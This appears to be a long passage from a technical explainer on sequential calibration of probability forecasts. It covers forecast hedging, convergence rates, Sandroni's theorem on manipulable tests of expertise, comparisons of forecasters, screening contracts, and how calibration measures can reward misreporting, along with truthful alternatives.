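$$2\bigl[p_1e(c_1)+p_2e(c_2)\bigr](a-c_2)+\frac{2p_1e(c_1)}{N}.$$

The odds make the bracketed term zero, so the average does not depend on the weather, a. On day 6 it is 2 × 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.15 whether or not it rains. The remaining term depends on the distance between neighbouring forecasts, which is smaller when the list of possible forecasts is finer.

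The middle term, −e(c)², lowers the sum. Since p₁e(c₁) is half the average of |e|, the first two terms sum to the average of |e|/N − e², which is at most 1/(4N²). The long-run expected calibration score is therefore at most 1/(4N²). The ECE is never larger than the square root of the calibration score, so its long-run expected value is at most 1/(2N), which is 0.125 for the five forecasts in the table and 0.01 for a list of 51 forecasts.

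No forecaster restricted to the same list of forecasts can guarantee a smaller error. If it rains with an independent chance of 12.5% every day, the nearest forecasts on the list are 0% and 25%, so even a forecaster that knows the true chance will miss it by at least 12.5 percentage points.

### Backcasting

Foster and Hart call their principle forecast hedging, by analogy with an investor who offsets one risk with another. They suggest that "backcasting" is a better name for the procedure than "forecasting", because it doesn't predict tomorrow's weather. The forecaster looks at its past errors and picks numbers whose errors will tend to offset them. The events need not be related, so the same procedure would work for a sequence that mixed rain, football results and court rulings.

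The procedure's forecasts can also vary without carrying any information. Suppose the rainmaker gives up and it rains with an independent 30% chance each day. With the five forecasts in the table, the error at 25% settles near +0.05 and the error at 50% near −0.20. The forecaster then announces 25% on about 80% of days and 50% on the other 20%. Its average forecast is 30%, which matches the chance of rain, and its ECE is about 0.08. But it rains on 30% of the days in both groups, so the resolution is zero. A reader might think the forecaster had evidence of rain on the 50% days, when it had only drawn a random number.

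Foster and Hart think the procedure's simplicity may help explain why so many public forecasters of elections and sport are well calibrated. They don't claim that those forecasters hedge on purpose. They propose checking whether a forecaster's current errors tend to offset its past ones, and note that evaluators also judge such forecasters by Brier scores, which are harder to do well on.

### How fast the error can shrink

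Researchers usually state these guarantees in terms of the cumulative error, which is the ECE multiplied by the number of days T. Hart's bound on the cumulative error is of the order of T^(2/3), because the best N is about T^(1/3). A larger N gives a finer list of forecasts, which reduces the rounding error, T/N, but spreads the days more thinly and so increases the chance error, √(NT). Zhang (2026) describes the same tradeoff in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*. Hart's bound on the ECE itself therefore shrinks as T^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many days.

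For two decades nobody knew whether a forecaster could guarantee a cumulative error that grows more slowly than T^(2/3). The only general lower limit was about √T, the error that fair coin tosses leave even when the forecaster knows the odds and announces 50%. Qiao and Valiant raised this limit to T^0.528 in 2021. In *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024) proved that some forecaster achieves T^(2/3 − ε) for some unspecified constant ε > 0, and that no forecaster can guarantee less than the order of T^0.54389. That lower limit holds even if the rainmaker ignores the forecasts and settles the weather in advance.

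Their improvement comes from cancelling old errors more cleverly. Suppose the forecaster knows today's chance of rain, as in the first half of Hart's proof. If it has rained too often on the 40% days and today's chance is 35%, announcing 40% will on average cancel some of the old error, because rain is less likely than the forecast. Dagan and colleagues translate this into a board game played on a row of cells. One player points to an empty cell, which represents today's chance of rain, and the other puts a plus or a minus in it, which represents an error in one direction. The second player may also remove any plus to the right of that cell and any minus to the left, since today's forecast could cancel those errors. The fewer signs the second player can leave on the board, the smaller the calibration error. As in Hart's proof, the minimax theorem then removes the assumption that the forecaster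 knows the chances.

That last step again shows only that a strategy exists. In July 2026, Zhang gave the first algorithm below T^(2/3) that a computer can run in a reasonable time, although multiplying the number of days by ten multiplies the computing time by over 3,000. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, gave the first numerical value for the exponent, 0.662942288. Ignoring constant factors, this lowers the bound by only about 5% at a million days, and halving the ECE takes about 7.8 times as many days instead of 8. The lower limit of Dagan and colleagues would allow a factor of about 4.6, and nobody knows where between 4.6 and 7.8 the true factor is.

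A forecaster can approach calibration faster when it is measured in a way that treats nearby forecasts alike. One such measure, the calibration distance, is the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make the record perfectly calibrated. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, report that a procedure published in 2025 keeps this distance to at most 2√T + 1 after T days, whatever the outcomes. After 1,000 days, an average change of 6.4 percentage points per forecast would therefore be enough to make the record perfectly calibrated, and after a million days, 0.2 points would be enough.

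Ji and Gu proved that no forecaster can guarantee an error that grows more slowly than √T, either for this distance or for the smooth calibration error, which compares forecasts with outcomes using weights that change only gradually from one forecast to the next. Their rainmaker raises the chance of rain as the number of rainy days exceeds the sum of the forecasts by more, and lowers it as the number falls further short. Once the imbalance reaches a third of √T, the rainmaker repeats the same weather until the end, so the forecaster can't undo the imbalance. Every forecaster has an expected cumulative smooth calibration error of at least (9/155)√T against this opponent. The best possible growth rate is therefore known for these smoother measures, but not for ECE.

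### What the guarantee requires

All of these results assume a long run. The rainmaker can make the hedging procedure badly calibrated in the first few days, and in the table its ECE is still 0.47 after eight days. If an evaluator checks a forecaster after fifty days, Hart's bound, with the best choice of N, guarantees only that the expected ECE is at most about 0.26.

The guarantee for ECE also requires the rainmaker to decide the weather without knowing which forecast the forecaster randomly picked. If the rainmaker sees the forecast first, the old strategy of making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% works against a randomising forecaster too. This isn't a problem for real weather, which forecasts don't affect, but it could be for events such as elections, where people may respond to what they read. Foster and Hart show that forecasters can avoid the problem by aiming for smooth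 calibration, which pools nearby forecasts such as 49% and 51% before comparing them with the weather. Forecasters can guarantee smooth calibration without randomising, so the guarantee holds even if everyone knows the forecast in advance.

The requirement that matters most for evaluation is feedback. Hedging works by correcting past errors, so the forecaster has to learn the outcomes of earlier forecasts before it makes later ones, though not immediately. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives procedures that work with delayed outcomes, even for a stricter standard that requires calibration under many different ways of selecting the cases.

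If outcomes arrive up to n rounds late, the forecaster can run n copies of its procedure and use them in turn, so that the outcome of each copy's last forecast arrives before that copy forecasts again. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) describes this method for a different problem, predicting a range that should contain the outcome. Each copy handles only T/n of the T rounds, so under Hart's bound the forecaster needs n times as many rounds for the same guarantee. For example, if outcomes arrive thirty days late, guaranteeing an expected ECE of 0.1 takes 30,000 daily forecasts instead of 1,000.

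Now suppose that an evaluator hands over 1,000 questions, collects all the answers at once, and scores them after the last question resolves. The delay is as long as the whole test, so there are 1,000 copies with one question each, and none gets feedback it can use. The game between the forecaster and the rainmaker therefore lasts only one round, despite the 1,000 questions.

In fact no method at all can guarantee a good result on such a batch. Let m be the average of the forecasts. If every event happens, the observed frequency is 1 at every forecast, and the ECE is 1 − m. If no event happens, the ECE is m. These two numbers add up to 1, so in at least one of the two cases the expected ECE is 0.5 or more, however the forecaster chose its numbers and whether or not it randomised. Increasing the number of questions from 1,000 to a million changes nothing. The best available guarantee is 0.5,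 and a forecaster gets it by saying 50% every time. (The argument assumes that the events really could all happen or all fail to happen, which is not the case if the batch pairs each question with its negation.)

Scoring the questions in waves helps the uninformed forecaster only a little. If the same 1,000 questions come in ten waves of 100, with results after each wave, the forecaster can run 100 copies of its procedure for ten rounds each. Hart's bound then guarantees an expected ECE of at most about 0.44, only slightly below 0.5.

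Foster and Vohra's guarantee does not hold when forecasts are scored in one batch at the end, but a forecaster that already knows the base rate can still pass the calibration check by forecasting that rate every time.

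## Whether stricter tests can tell knowledge from ignorance

Suppose the weather keeps alternating between two dry days and two rainy days. A forecaster that says 50% every day is calibrated, because it rains on half the days. Foster and Vohra use this pattern to show how an evaluator might expose such a forecaster by checking parts of the record separately. Checking odd and even days separately isn't enough, since it rains on half of each. Checking the days that follow two dry days does expose the forecaster, because it always rains on those days and the forecast is still 50%.

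### Checking rules and multicalibration

A checking rule determines at the end of each day whether to mark the next day, using only the record so far. A rule might mark every even-numbered day, every prime-numbered day, or every day that follows two dry days. The evaluator then compares forecasts with the frequency of rain on the marked days alone, separately for each range of forecasts.

Any finite set of rules misses some simple patterns, so an evaluator might apply every rule that a computer program could carry out. There are infinitely many such rules, but they are countable, so they can be put in a numbered list. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that a forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can pass every rule on such a list in the long run, whatever the weather does. Lehrer had proved this in 2001 for rules that select days by past outcomes alone.

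The forecaster in these results starts out ignorant but learns something from the record. In the 00110011 pattern, for example, to be calibrated on days that follow two dry days, it has to forecast a nearly 100% chance of rain on them. Adding rules therefore makes the forecasts more informative. But Foster and Vohra point out that the guarantee covers only the past. By some distant date, past forecasts will match past outcomes, but this doesn't ensure that the next forecast will be any good.

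An evaluator who applied every conceivable rule, rather than a countable list, would fail true experts too. Whatever sequence a fair coin produces, some rule selects exactly the tosses that come up heads, and on those tosses a correct forecast of 50% looks badly wrong.

A similar idea in machine learning, multicalibration, requires calibration within each of a chosen collection of groups. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a disease-risk model that is calibrated over the whole population but not for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to affect the overall error much.

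Multicalibration would also have separated forecasters A and B, which had the same ECE over the same 1,000 questions. If the evaluator checks the half where B forecast 10% separately from the half where it forecast 50%, A's constant 30% is off by 20 percentage points in each, and B still passes. Whenever groups have different frequencies, a constant forecast fails, so a forecaster that passes must be informative. Gopalan and Hu report that multicalibration over a rich enough collection of groups also implies low losses under many loss functions at once.

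The evaluator has to choose the groups, though, and multicalibration reveals little about differences within them. Multicalibration also does not show that a forecaster knew anything at the start, because procedures like Farina and Perdomo's achieve it by learning from outcomes as they arrive.

### Sandroni's theorem

Checking rules all compare forecasts with frequencies. The main obstacle to doing better with a different kind of test is a theorem by Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*. The theorem covers any test that lasts a fixed number of days, however it turns the forecasts and outcomes into a pass or a fail.

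Call a rule that gives the chance of rain each day, in light of the weather so far, a theory. One theory describes how the weather really comes about, and a true expert knows it and announces its probabilities. Suppose a true expert passes the test with probability at least 1 − ε (say 95%), whichever theory is the right one. Sandroni proved that an uninformed forecaster can then also pass with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the weather does. If T(s, P) = 1 means that the forecasts of theory P pass the test on the weather sequence s, the theorem states that if

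$$\Pr_{s\sim P}\bigl[T(s,P)=1\bigr]\ge 1-\varepsilon\quad\text{for every theory }P,$$

then there is a lottery ζ over theories such that

$$\Pr_{P\sim \zeta}\bigl[T(s,P)=1\bigr]\ge 1-\varepsilon\quad\text{for every sequence }s.$$

In the first line the theory is fixed and the weather is random, while in the second the forecaster draws its theory at random and the weather is fixed, perhaps by an opponent.

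Suppose a test judges a single day's rain forecast and must give an expert who knows the true chance of rain at least a 95% chance of passing. If the true chance is 50%, the expert says 50%. The test must pass that forecast whether or not it rains, because failing it in either case would reject the expert half the time. An uninformed forecaster can therefore always pass by saying 50%.

Over more days, a forecaster who always says 50% is no longer safe. Ten days have 1,024 possible weather sequences, and the test may fail this forecaster on up to 51 of them, such as the 22 in which it rains on at most one day or at least nine. An uninformed forecaster can instead choose at random among theories that fail on different sequences, with odds set so that, whichever sequence occurs, the chosen theory has at most a 5% chance of failing.

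The proof that such odds always exist adds one step to the minimax argument that Hart used for calibration. Drawing a theory at random gives Nature no advantage, because a lottery over theories also gives a chance of rain for each day, so it is itself a theory. A forecaster that knew the lottery could therefore announce its probabilities and pass.

Keeping the test secret doesn't solve the problem. Foster and Vohra note that a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random mixture of known tests, and a mixture of tests that pass true experts also passes true experts. Setting a pass mark on a strictly proper score doesn't help either, because the evaluator would have to know in advance how predictable the weather is. The forecaster does need some idea of which test it will face, however, because no single strategy can pass every test of this kind. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert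 Testing*, describes the ignorant forecaster in these results as one who knows only the test.

In 2008, Olszewski and Sandroni extended the theorem to tests without a fixed end, which may take forever to pass a forecaster but must reach any decision to fail it after finitely many days. *Many Inspections Are Manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) removed the finite limit on failing. Its result covers infinitely long records and every Borel test, a technical class that includes any test an evaluator would plausibly use.

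These results assume that the test uses only the forecasts for the weather that actually occurred, that the forecaster has unlimited computing power, that the weather could follow any theory, and that the evaluator judges each forecaster alone. An evaluator may be able to drop these assumptions.

### Asking about weather that never happened

A daily forecaster reveals only what it expects given the weather so far. Before the first day, an evaluator could instead ask for a complete theory of what the forecaster would predict after every possible sequence of weather, including those that never occur.

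*A True Expert Knows which Question Should be Asked* (Dekel and Feinberg, 2004) proposes a test in which the evaluator asks the expert for a set of infinite weather sequences that the expert is certain will include the real one. The set must be small in a topological sense known as first category. This means it is a countable union of collections, each of which can be ruled out by some finite run of further weather, whatever has happened so far. If it rains with an independent 30% chance each day, the expert can name the set of all sequences in which the long-run frequency of rain is 30%.

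Dekel and Feinberg prove that every theory gives probability one to some topologically small set of sequences. They also prove that, for any given small set, only a topologically small collection of theories give it any chance of containing the real sequence. An uninformed forecaster who names a small set therefore fails under most theories in this topological sense, but not under most of the theories people use. For example, the sequences in which the frequency of rain settles down to *some* limit form a small set, and the real sequence is certain to be among them if the weather is stationary, meaning that its statistics don't change over time. A forecaster who knows only that the weather is stationary could name that set and pass.

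A forecaster can also pass some versions of this test by choosing its answer at random. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, built a test that defeats every random strategy. Their test compares the weather with infinitely many reference sequences, but a version with one sequence, endless dry weather, shows how it works. The evaluator uses the forecaster's theory to find the earliest day D for which the theory gives at most a 1% chance that the weather stays dry through day D and turns wet later. The forecaster fails if the weather does stay dry through day D and turns wet later.

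Let D be the first day for which a forecaster's theory gives at most a 1% chance that the first rain comes later. The test fails the forecaster if the first rain does come after D, so a true expert fails at most 1% of the time. If its theory is an independent 30% chance of rain each day, D is 13, because 0.7 to the power of 13 is just under 1%. An uninformed forecaster can choose its theory at random, but whatever odds it uses, there is some day T such that D is no later than T in at least 99% of its draws. If the first rain comes after T, the forecaster fails at least 99% of the time, so no strategy is safe on every sequence.

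The evaluator couldn't run this test on daily forecasts alone. Once it rains, the record contains the forecasts made during the dry spell, but D also depends on what the forecaster would have said if the spell had continued.

Although the test is not manipulable, an uninformed forecaster could easily pass it in practice. If its theory gives a 0.1% chance of rain each day, D is 4,603, and the forecaster fails only if the first twelve and a half years are dry, which won't happen in an ordinary climate. Olszewski and Sandroni say they don't claim that their test is likely to reject an uninformed expert. They also cite a limit on all tests that pass true experts. For any finite list of theories, an uninformed forecaster can make its chance of passing as close as it likes to the true expert's, whichever theory on the list is right. This limit applies when an evaluator wants to know whether the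 forecaster can tell a few rival models apart.

### Limiting the forecaster's computing power

Sandroni's theorem shows that a strategy exists, but the forecaster might not be able to compute it. Fortnow and Vohra (2009) designed a test that uses this limit. The test treats the sequence of zeros and ones as a number followed by a proposed list of its factors, such as 15 followed by 3 and 5. If the list is correct, the test fails any forecaster that gave the sequence a low probability.

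Checking the factors takes only multiplication, so the test is fast. A true expert passes because, if nature is likely to produce one particular correct sequence, the expert knows that sequence from the start. An uninformed forecaster sees the number first and would have to work out its factors before they appear. Nobody knows an efficient way to do this for large numbers on an ordinary computer, and many encryption schemes depend on this difficulty.

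Foster and Vohra advise suspicion when a forecaster passes a test far simpler than itself. But few real records contain factorisations, and limits on computing power don't protect the ordinary calibration check, because a forecaster can manipulate it using a tally of its own past errors, as in Foster and Hart's procedure.

### Restricting what the weather can do

An evaluator who knows something about the weather can require forecasts to fit that knowledge. Suppose rain has the same unknown chance every day, independently of other days. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) gives a test for this case, in which the forecaster must announce the same number every day and passes if that number equals the long-run frequency of rain.

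The test also works over 1,000 days. The forecaster must give the same forecast every day, and passes if it is within five percentage points of the observed frequency. An expert who knows the true chance passes at least 99.8% of the time. An uninformed forecaster can guarantee a pass rate of at most about 10%, by picking its forecast at random from 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Sandroni's theorem doesn't apply, because a lottery over constant chances is not itself a constant chance. For example, if nature uses either 20% or 80% with equal odds, a forecaster that knows this would forecast 50% on the first day and adjust later, which the test forbids.

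A calibration check on a batch of questions relies on a similar restriction. No method can guarantee a low ECE when all the answers arrive at the end. This is consistent with Sandroni's theorem, which doesn't cover the check because a true expert can fail it. If a single cause makes 1,000 events either all happen or all fail to happen, with equal odds, the expert correctly says 50% for each and has an ECE of 0.5. The check is reliable for experts only if the events are mostly independent, which the evaluator has to assume.

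This escape fails if the evaluator also allows theories in which nature draws the chance of rain once, by lottery, and then keeps it fixed. Statisticians call these theories exchangeable, because the order of wet and dry days doesn't affect the probability of a sequence. A lottery over exchangeable theories is also an exchangeable theory, so the minimax argument works again. Sandroni and Shmaya show that an uninformed forecaster can manipulate any test on finitely many days that passes true experts, even if the forecasts must all fit some exchangeable theory.

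With an infinite record, however, they construct a test that an uninformed forecaster can't manipulate. The infinite sequence of outcomes reveals the chance of rain that nature drew, and the infinite sequence of forecasts reveals the lottery the forecaster believed in. The evaluator can then apply a version of Olszewski and Sandroni's test to that lottery and the chance nature drew. Finite data can reveal the chance of rain to any desired precision, but that still isn't enough for such a test.

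This probably doesn't matter to someone who only wants forecasts. In the exchangeable case, an uninformed forecaster can start by treating all chances of rain as equally likely, which means forecasting (r + 1)/(t + 2) after r rainy days out of t. After 300 rainy days in 1,000, its forecast is 30.04%, practically the same as that of an expert who knew from the start that the chance was 30%. The infinite test detects the forecaster's initial ignorance only after that ignorance has stopped mattering to its forecasts.

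Al-Najjar, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Weinstein (2010) use a restriction closer to how evaluators might think about real experts. They assume that a forecaster can learn the theory from data, and that at some point new data will barely change its predictions about the distant future. The forecaster must name in advance the date by which it will have learned enough to make sharp predictions of future frequencies. An expert who knows the theory can name a date and then make accurate predictions, and they prove that an uninformed forecaster can't pass this test. But the evaluator must be confident that the world is learnable in this sense, and must wait past the chosen date.

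### Comparing forecasters

Evaluators often have more than one forecaster to choose from. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a cross-calibration test, which groups days by the forecasts of all the forecasters. If one forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on certain days and another gives 30% on the same days, the frequency of rain on those days can't match both. Both might still pass an ordinary calibration test, because each forecaster's errors on those days could cancel out against errors on other days with the same forecast.

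Cross-calibration distinguishes forecaster A from forecaster B, as multicalibration does, but the evaluator doesn't have to know which questions to check separately, because B's forecasts show how to group them.

Feinberg and Stewart prove that a true expert passes with probability one, whatever the others do. In the presence of a true expert, an uninformed forecaster can pass only by staying close to the expert's forecasts on all but finitely many days. Any given strategy does this for only a topologically small set of theories. The proof also gives a version of the test that produces a result in finite time, but the time may depend on the strategy and the theory.

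Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) compare two forecasters by multiplying the probabilities each gave to what happened and selecting the one with the larger product. Suppose the chance of rain is 70% every day, and one forecaster says 70% while the other says 50%. If it rains on 70 of the first 100 days, the first forecaster's product is about 3,700 times the second's. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that an uninformed forecaster is unlikely to beat a true expert unless its forecasts are close to the truth on all but a fixed number of days. That number doesn't depend on the expert's theory or the uninformed forecaster's strategy, so the evaluator can know in advance how many days of clear disagreement make the test likely to select the expert.

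Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, score the two forecasters by dividing each one's product by the sum of both. If one forecaster's probabilities are correct, the chance that the other ends up with more than 99% of the total is at most 1 in 99, whatever its strategy. They also prove that no test can always identify the informed forecaster. If two forecasters disagree on the first day and agree from then on, we cannot determine which was right on the first day, however much data we collect.

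A forecaster can win a comparison without knowing anything. Kavaler and Smorodinsky consider a fair coin that decides whether it rains, with one forecaster saying 60% every day and the other saying 10%. Both are wrong, but a sensible comparison will favour the first. Olszewski and Sandroni show in another 2009 paper that if a comparative test is designed to accept a forecaster that knows the truth, several uninformed forecasters working independently can each pass it, whatever the data turn out to be.

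Feinberg and Stewart partly avoid this result by making their test stricter, so that forecasts on neighbouring intervals can't both count as right when the frequency falls on the border between them. Two uninformed forecasters that randomise independently then can't both pass, except on a topologically small set of weather sequences. But the stricter test fails some true experts, such as one whose correct forecasts approach a border without reaching it. It also doesn't work against collusion, because cross-calibration reduces to ordinary calibration when two forecasters always announce the same number.

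### Contracts that only experts accept

The terms of a contract may separate experts from charlatans even if the test alone does not. Olszewski and Sandroni describe a contract that pays a forecaster for its theory and fines it if the theory later fails a test. Suppose the fee is 1,000, the fine is 10,000 and a true expert fails 5% of the time. The expert expects to gain 500 and accepts. If the test is manipulable, an uninformed forecaster can also be sure of an expected gain of 500, so it accepts too. If the test is not manipulable, there is always some weather in which the uninformed forecaster is nearly certain to pay the fine. But it refuses only if it judges the contract by that worst case, so a forecaster that rules out such weather, for example twelve dry years, will accept.

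Changing the payments doesn't solve this problem. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) restates Olszewski and Sandroni's 2007 result that if all experts would accept a contract, so would all charlatans. The result assumes that experts differ from charlatans only in what they already know. In Whitmeyer and Zhang's version, experts may be unsure which theory is right, so for any beliefs a charlatan might have, there is an expert with practically the same beliefs. The contract offers both the same payments, so if the expert gains by accepting, so does the charlatan.

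Whitmeyer and Zhang define an expert as someone who can find things out. Under their contract, the forecaster receives a fee, names the outcome they consider least likely, and pays a fine if that outcome occurs. In their example, there are two possible outcomes and two theories, each of which gives a different outcome a 75% chance. An expert, unlike a charlatan, can run a pilot study that points to the right theory 75% of the time.

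Suppose the fee is 450, the fine is 1,000 and the study costs 50. A charlatan who thinks the theories equally likely has a 50% chance of paying the fine, expects to lose 50 and refuses. An expert with the same initial belief runs the study and names the outcome that the study makes less likely. That outcome occurs 37.5% of the time, so the expert expects to gain 450 − 375 − 50 = 25 and accepts. Experts who already lean strongly towards one theory expect to gain without running the study.

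Charlatans with strong opinions also accept the contract. A charlatan who is 80% sure of one theory, even without good reason, estimates a 35% chance of paying the fine, expects to gain 100 and accepts. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that any contract acceptable to every expert will also be accepted by charlatans with certain beliefs. The contract also requires the evaluator to know roughly how much research improves the experts' forecasts and what it costs.

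Many evaluators don't need to know whether a forecaster is an expert. Olszewski and Pęski (2011) observe in *The Principal-Agent Approach to Testing Experts* that the literature on testing experts does not specify what the evaluator gains by finding out, whereas statistical decision theory treats information as a means to better decisions. On that view, a forecaster that learns quickly is useful regardless of what it knew at the start.

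Comparing two forecasters is the most practical way around Sandroni's theorem, because it needs only their forecasts on the same questions and a record of what happened. The evaluator can supply one of them, such as a forecaster that always states the base rate. If no better forecast than the base rate is possible, Kavaler and Smorodinsky's bound means that the forecaster being tested will rarely pull far ahead, however cleverly it hedges. A large and lasting lead is therefore evidence that its forecasts contain information that the base rate doesn't, although it may have learned that information during the test. The evaluator can prevent it from learning from the answers by asking all the questions at once, but then has to judge whether the events are independent enough for the result to mean much. The tests that rely on infinite records or factoring mainly show the theorem's limits.

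## Why a calibration score can reward misreporting

A forecaster who knows the true probabilities can often expect a better calibration score by announcing something else. Tests of expertise assume that such a forecaster will announce the true probabilities, but scoring by calibration can give the forecaster a reason to misreport, even without any wish to influence whoever reads the forecast.

Suppose an expert forecasts the chance of rain on each of 300 days. On each of the first 100 days, rain has an independent 50% chance. The next 100 days are certain to be dry, and the last 100 are certain to be wet. The expert knows all this, so the honest forecasts are 50%, then 0%, then 100%. By chance, it rains on 56 of the first 100 days.

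After day 100, rain has followed 56 of the expert's 100 forecasts of 50%, which is slightly too often. The expert can correct its calibration by forecasting 50% on 12 later days that it knows will be dry. Rain has then followed 56 of its 112 forecasts of 50%, which is exactly half.

| Strategy | Days at 50% | Rainy days at 50% | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 100 | 56 | 0.02 | 0.083 |
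| 50% on 12 dry days as well | 112 | 56 | 0 | 0.093 |
| 50% every day | 300 | 156 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

The misreporting expert can reach an ECE of zero however the coins fall, because it can use the wet days if the first 100 days have too little rain. It misreports on about eight days on average. The honest expert has an expected ECE of 0.013, entirely due to chance. The honest expert has the better Brier score, because the misreporting expert is off by 0.5 on 12 days when it could have been exactly right. People who rely on the misreporting expert's forecasts may carry an umbrella unnecessarily on those days.

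*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which days come in blocks of three: a day with a 50% chance of rain, a dry day and a wet day. An expert who knows this pattern says 50% on the first day of each block. If it rains that day, the expert says 50% again on the dry day, and otherwise says 50% on the wet day. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated after every block. But over 300 days the expert misreports on 100, and the Brier score is 0.167, twice the score for honest forecasts.

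Foster and Hart's hedging procedure also offsets past errors, but it does so because the forecaster has no better information. Here the expert ignores what it knows.

### Pooling forecasts when there is no feedback

An expert can also gain by misreporting when it must submit every forecast before learning any outcome. Suppose the events in the 1,000 questions used to compare forecasters A and B are independent, and half have a 10% chance and half a 50% chance. An honest expert reports these probabilities, as B did, and has an expected ECE of about 0.014. An expert that reports 30% for every question, as A did, has a lower expected ECE of about 0.010, because with a single forecast value, a surplus of events in one half can cancel a shortage in the other.

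Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that replacing all the forecasts in any record with their average never increases ECE, smooth calibration error or the calibration distance, whatever the outcomes were. In the 300-day example, the forecaster who says 50% every day ties with the honest expert on ECE, although those forecasts are uninformative.

The gap is much larger when honest forecasts rarely repeat. Hartline and colleagues consider events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. On 1,000 such events, an honest expert never repeats a forecast, so its expected ECE is about 0.48. A forecaster who always says 50% has an expected ECE of about 0.013. Even one who always says 51%, and is therefore miscalibrated, has an expected ECE of no more than 0.023. Putting the forecasts into bins shrinks the gap, but Hartline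 and colleagues note that the constant forecast still scores better on the binned versions of ECE.

### Truthfulness, completeness and soundness

A calibration measure is any rule that assigns a numerical error to a record of forecasts and outcomes. Haghtalab and colleagues call such a measure truthful if an honest forecaster can expect an error at least as low as any other forecaster's. More precisely, let p* be the forecasts of someone who knows how the weather comes about and always announces the chance of rain given the days so far. The measure M is truthful if

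$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[M(p^*,a)\bigr]\le \mathbb{E}\bigl[M(S,a)\bigr]$$

for every way of generating the outcomes a and every forecasting strategy S, including strategies that exploit full knowledge of the weather.

A measure that assigns zero to every record is truthful but useless, so a calibration measure must also be complete and sound. It is complete if a calibrated forecaster's average error tends to zero as the record grows, and sound if a miscalibrated forecaster's average error does not. The Brier score is truthful and sound but not complete, because an honest forecaster of fair coin flips has a Brier score of 0.25 no matter how many flips it forecasts.

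Haghtalab and colleagues checked the existing measures against these conditions, using simple cases such as a constant forecast to test completeness and soundness. None met all three. For ECE, they found cases in which a misreporting expert has an ECE of zero while the honest expert's ECE does not shrink as the record grows. The 300 days become such a case if the first 100 coins have slightly different biases, all between 49% and 51%. The honest expert never repeats a forecast on those days and has an ECE of about 0.17. The expert who says 50% for all of them and balances the record later still has an ECE of zero. Both figures stay the same in a longer record of the same kind.

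For smooth calibration error and the calibration distance, an honest expert's cumulative error over T days can be of the order of √T while a misreporting expert's is zero. A large gap also arises whenever the events are independent and their chances stay away from 0% and 100%. The honest expert's cumulative smooth calibration error is then of the order of √T, while some other strategy reduces it to a power of the logarithm of T, which grows far more slowly.

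A measure built from truthful scores can still reward misreporting. U-calibration takes the worst case over all proper scoring rules. Honesty is the best policy under any one rule fixed in advance, but the worst case depends on the outcomes and falls on the rule under which the forecaster was unluckiest. A strategic forecaster can guard against that bad luck by misreporting. U-calibration also limits the losses of people who act on the forecasts. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025), Qiao and Zhao proved that no complete measure with this property can be exactly truthful when outcomes arrive one at a time.

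### Scoring a random half of the days

Haghtalab and colleagues proposed a fix called the subsampled smooth calibration error. The evaluator tosses a coin for each day to decide whether it counts, then computes the smooth calibration error on the days that count. The measure is the average of this error over all possible selections.

Scoring a random half of the days weakens the incentive to misreport, because an expert can balance the whole record but not every random half of it. In the 300-day example, the misreporting expert forecasts 50% on 56 wet days and 56 dry days. A random half might contain 31 of the wet days and 25 of the dry ones. Averaged over the coin flips and the selections, the misreporting expert's cumulative error is about 2.1, compared with 2.8 for the honest expert. Misreporting now reduces the error by about a quarter instead of eliminating it.

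The main theorem of the 2024 paper shows that the honest expert's expected error is always at most a constant multiple of the lowest achievable expected error, and that the constant does not depend on the weather or the number of days. The measure is also complete and sound.

The theorem assumes that the weather doesn't react to the forecasts. Haghtalab and colleagues describe a case in which it does. Suppose that if the forecaster says 0% on the first day, every later day will be dry, and otherwise a fair coin decides the weather each day. A forecaster who always says 0% has a tiny error, while the honest one, who says 50%, accumulates an error of order √T over T days. The dishonest forecaster would also score better under practically any other calibration measure. Haghtalab and colleagues consider the case contrived.

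The repaired measure still does not test knowledge. The same paper proves that a forecaster who knows nothing can keep the cumulative error to the order of √T whatever the weather does. An honest expert forecasting fair coin flips can do no better than that order.

### Exact truthfulness when all forecasts come first

Hartline and colleagues removed the constant factor for batches of independent events, where the forecaster submits every forecast before seeing any outcome. Their measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error or ATB, draws a cutoff q at random between 0 and 1 and splits the forecasts into those below q and the rest. In each group it adds up the differences between forecasts and outcomes and squares the total. It then adds the two squares, divides by T², and averages over all values of q:

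$$\mathrm{ATB}=\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{1}{T^2}\left(\Bigl(\sum_{t:\,p_t<q}(p_t-a_t)\Bigr)^2+\Bigl(\sum_{t:\,p_t\ge q}(p_t-a_t)\Bigr)^2\right)\right].$$

The important difference between ATB and the ordinary calibration score is that only the ordinary score divides by the size of each group. Because of this division, chance adds about p(1 − p)/T to the ordinary score for every group, so a forecaster can reduce the contribution of chance by using fewer groups. On the 1,000 questions, the expert's expected ordinary score is 0.00034 if it reports honestly, but 0.00017 if it says 30% every time.

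Without the division, chance contributes the same total to the expected error however the forecaster groups its forecasts, because the variance of a sum of independent outcomes is the sum of their variances. The rest of the expected error comes from differences between the forecasts and the true probabilities, and is zero for an honest forecaster.

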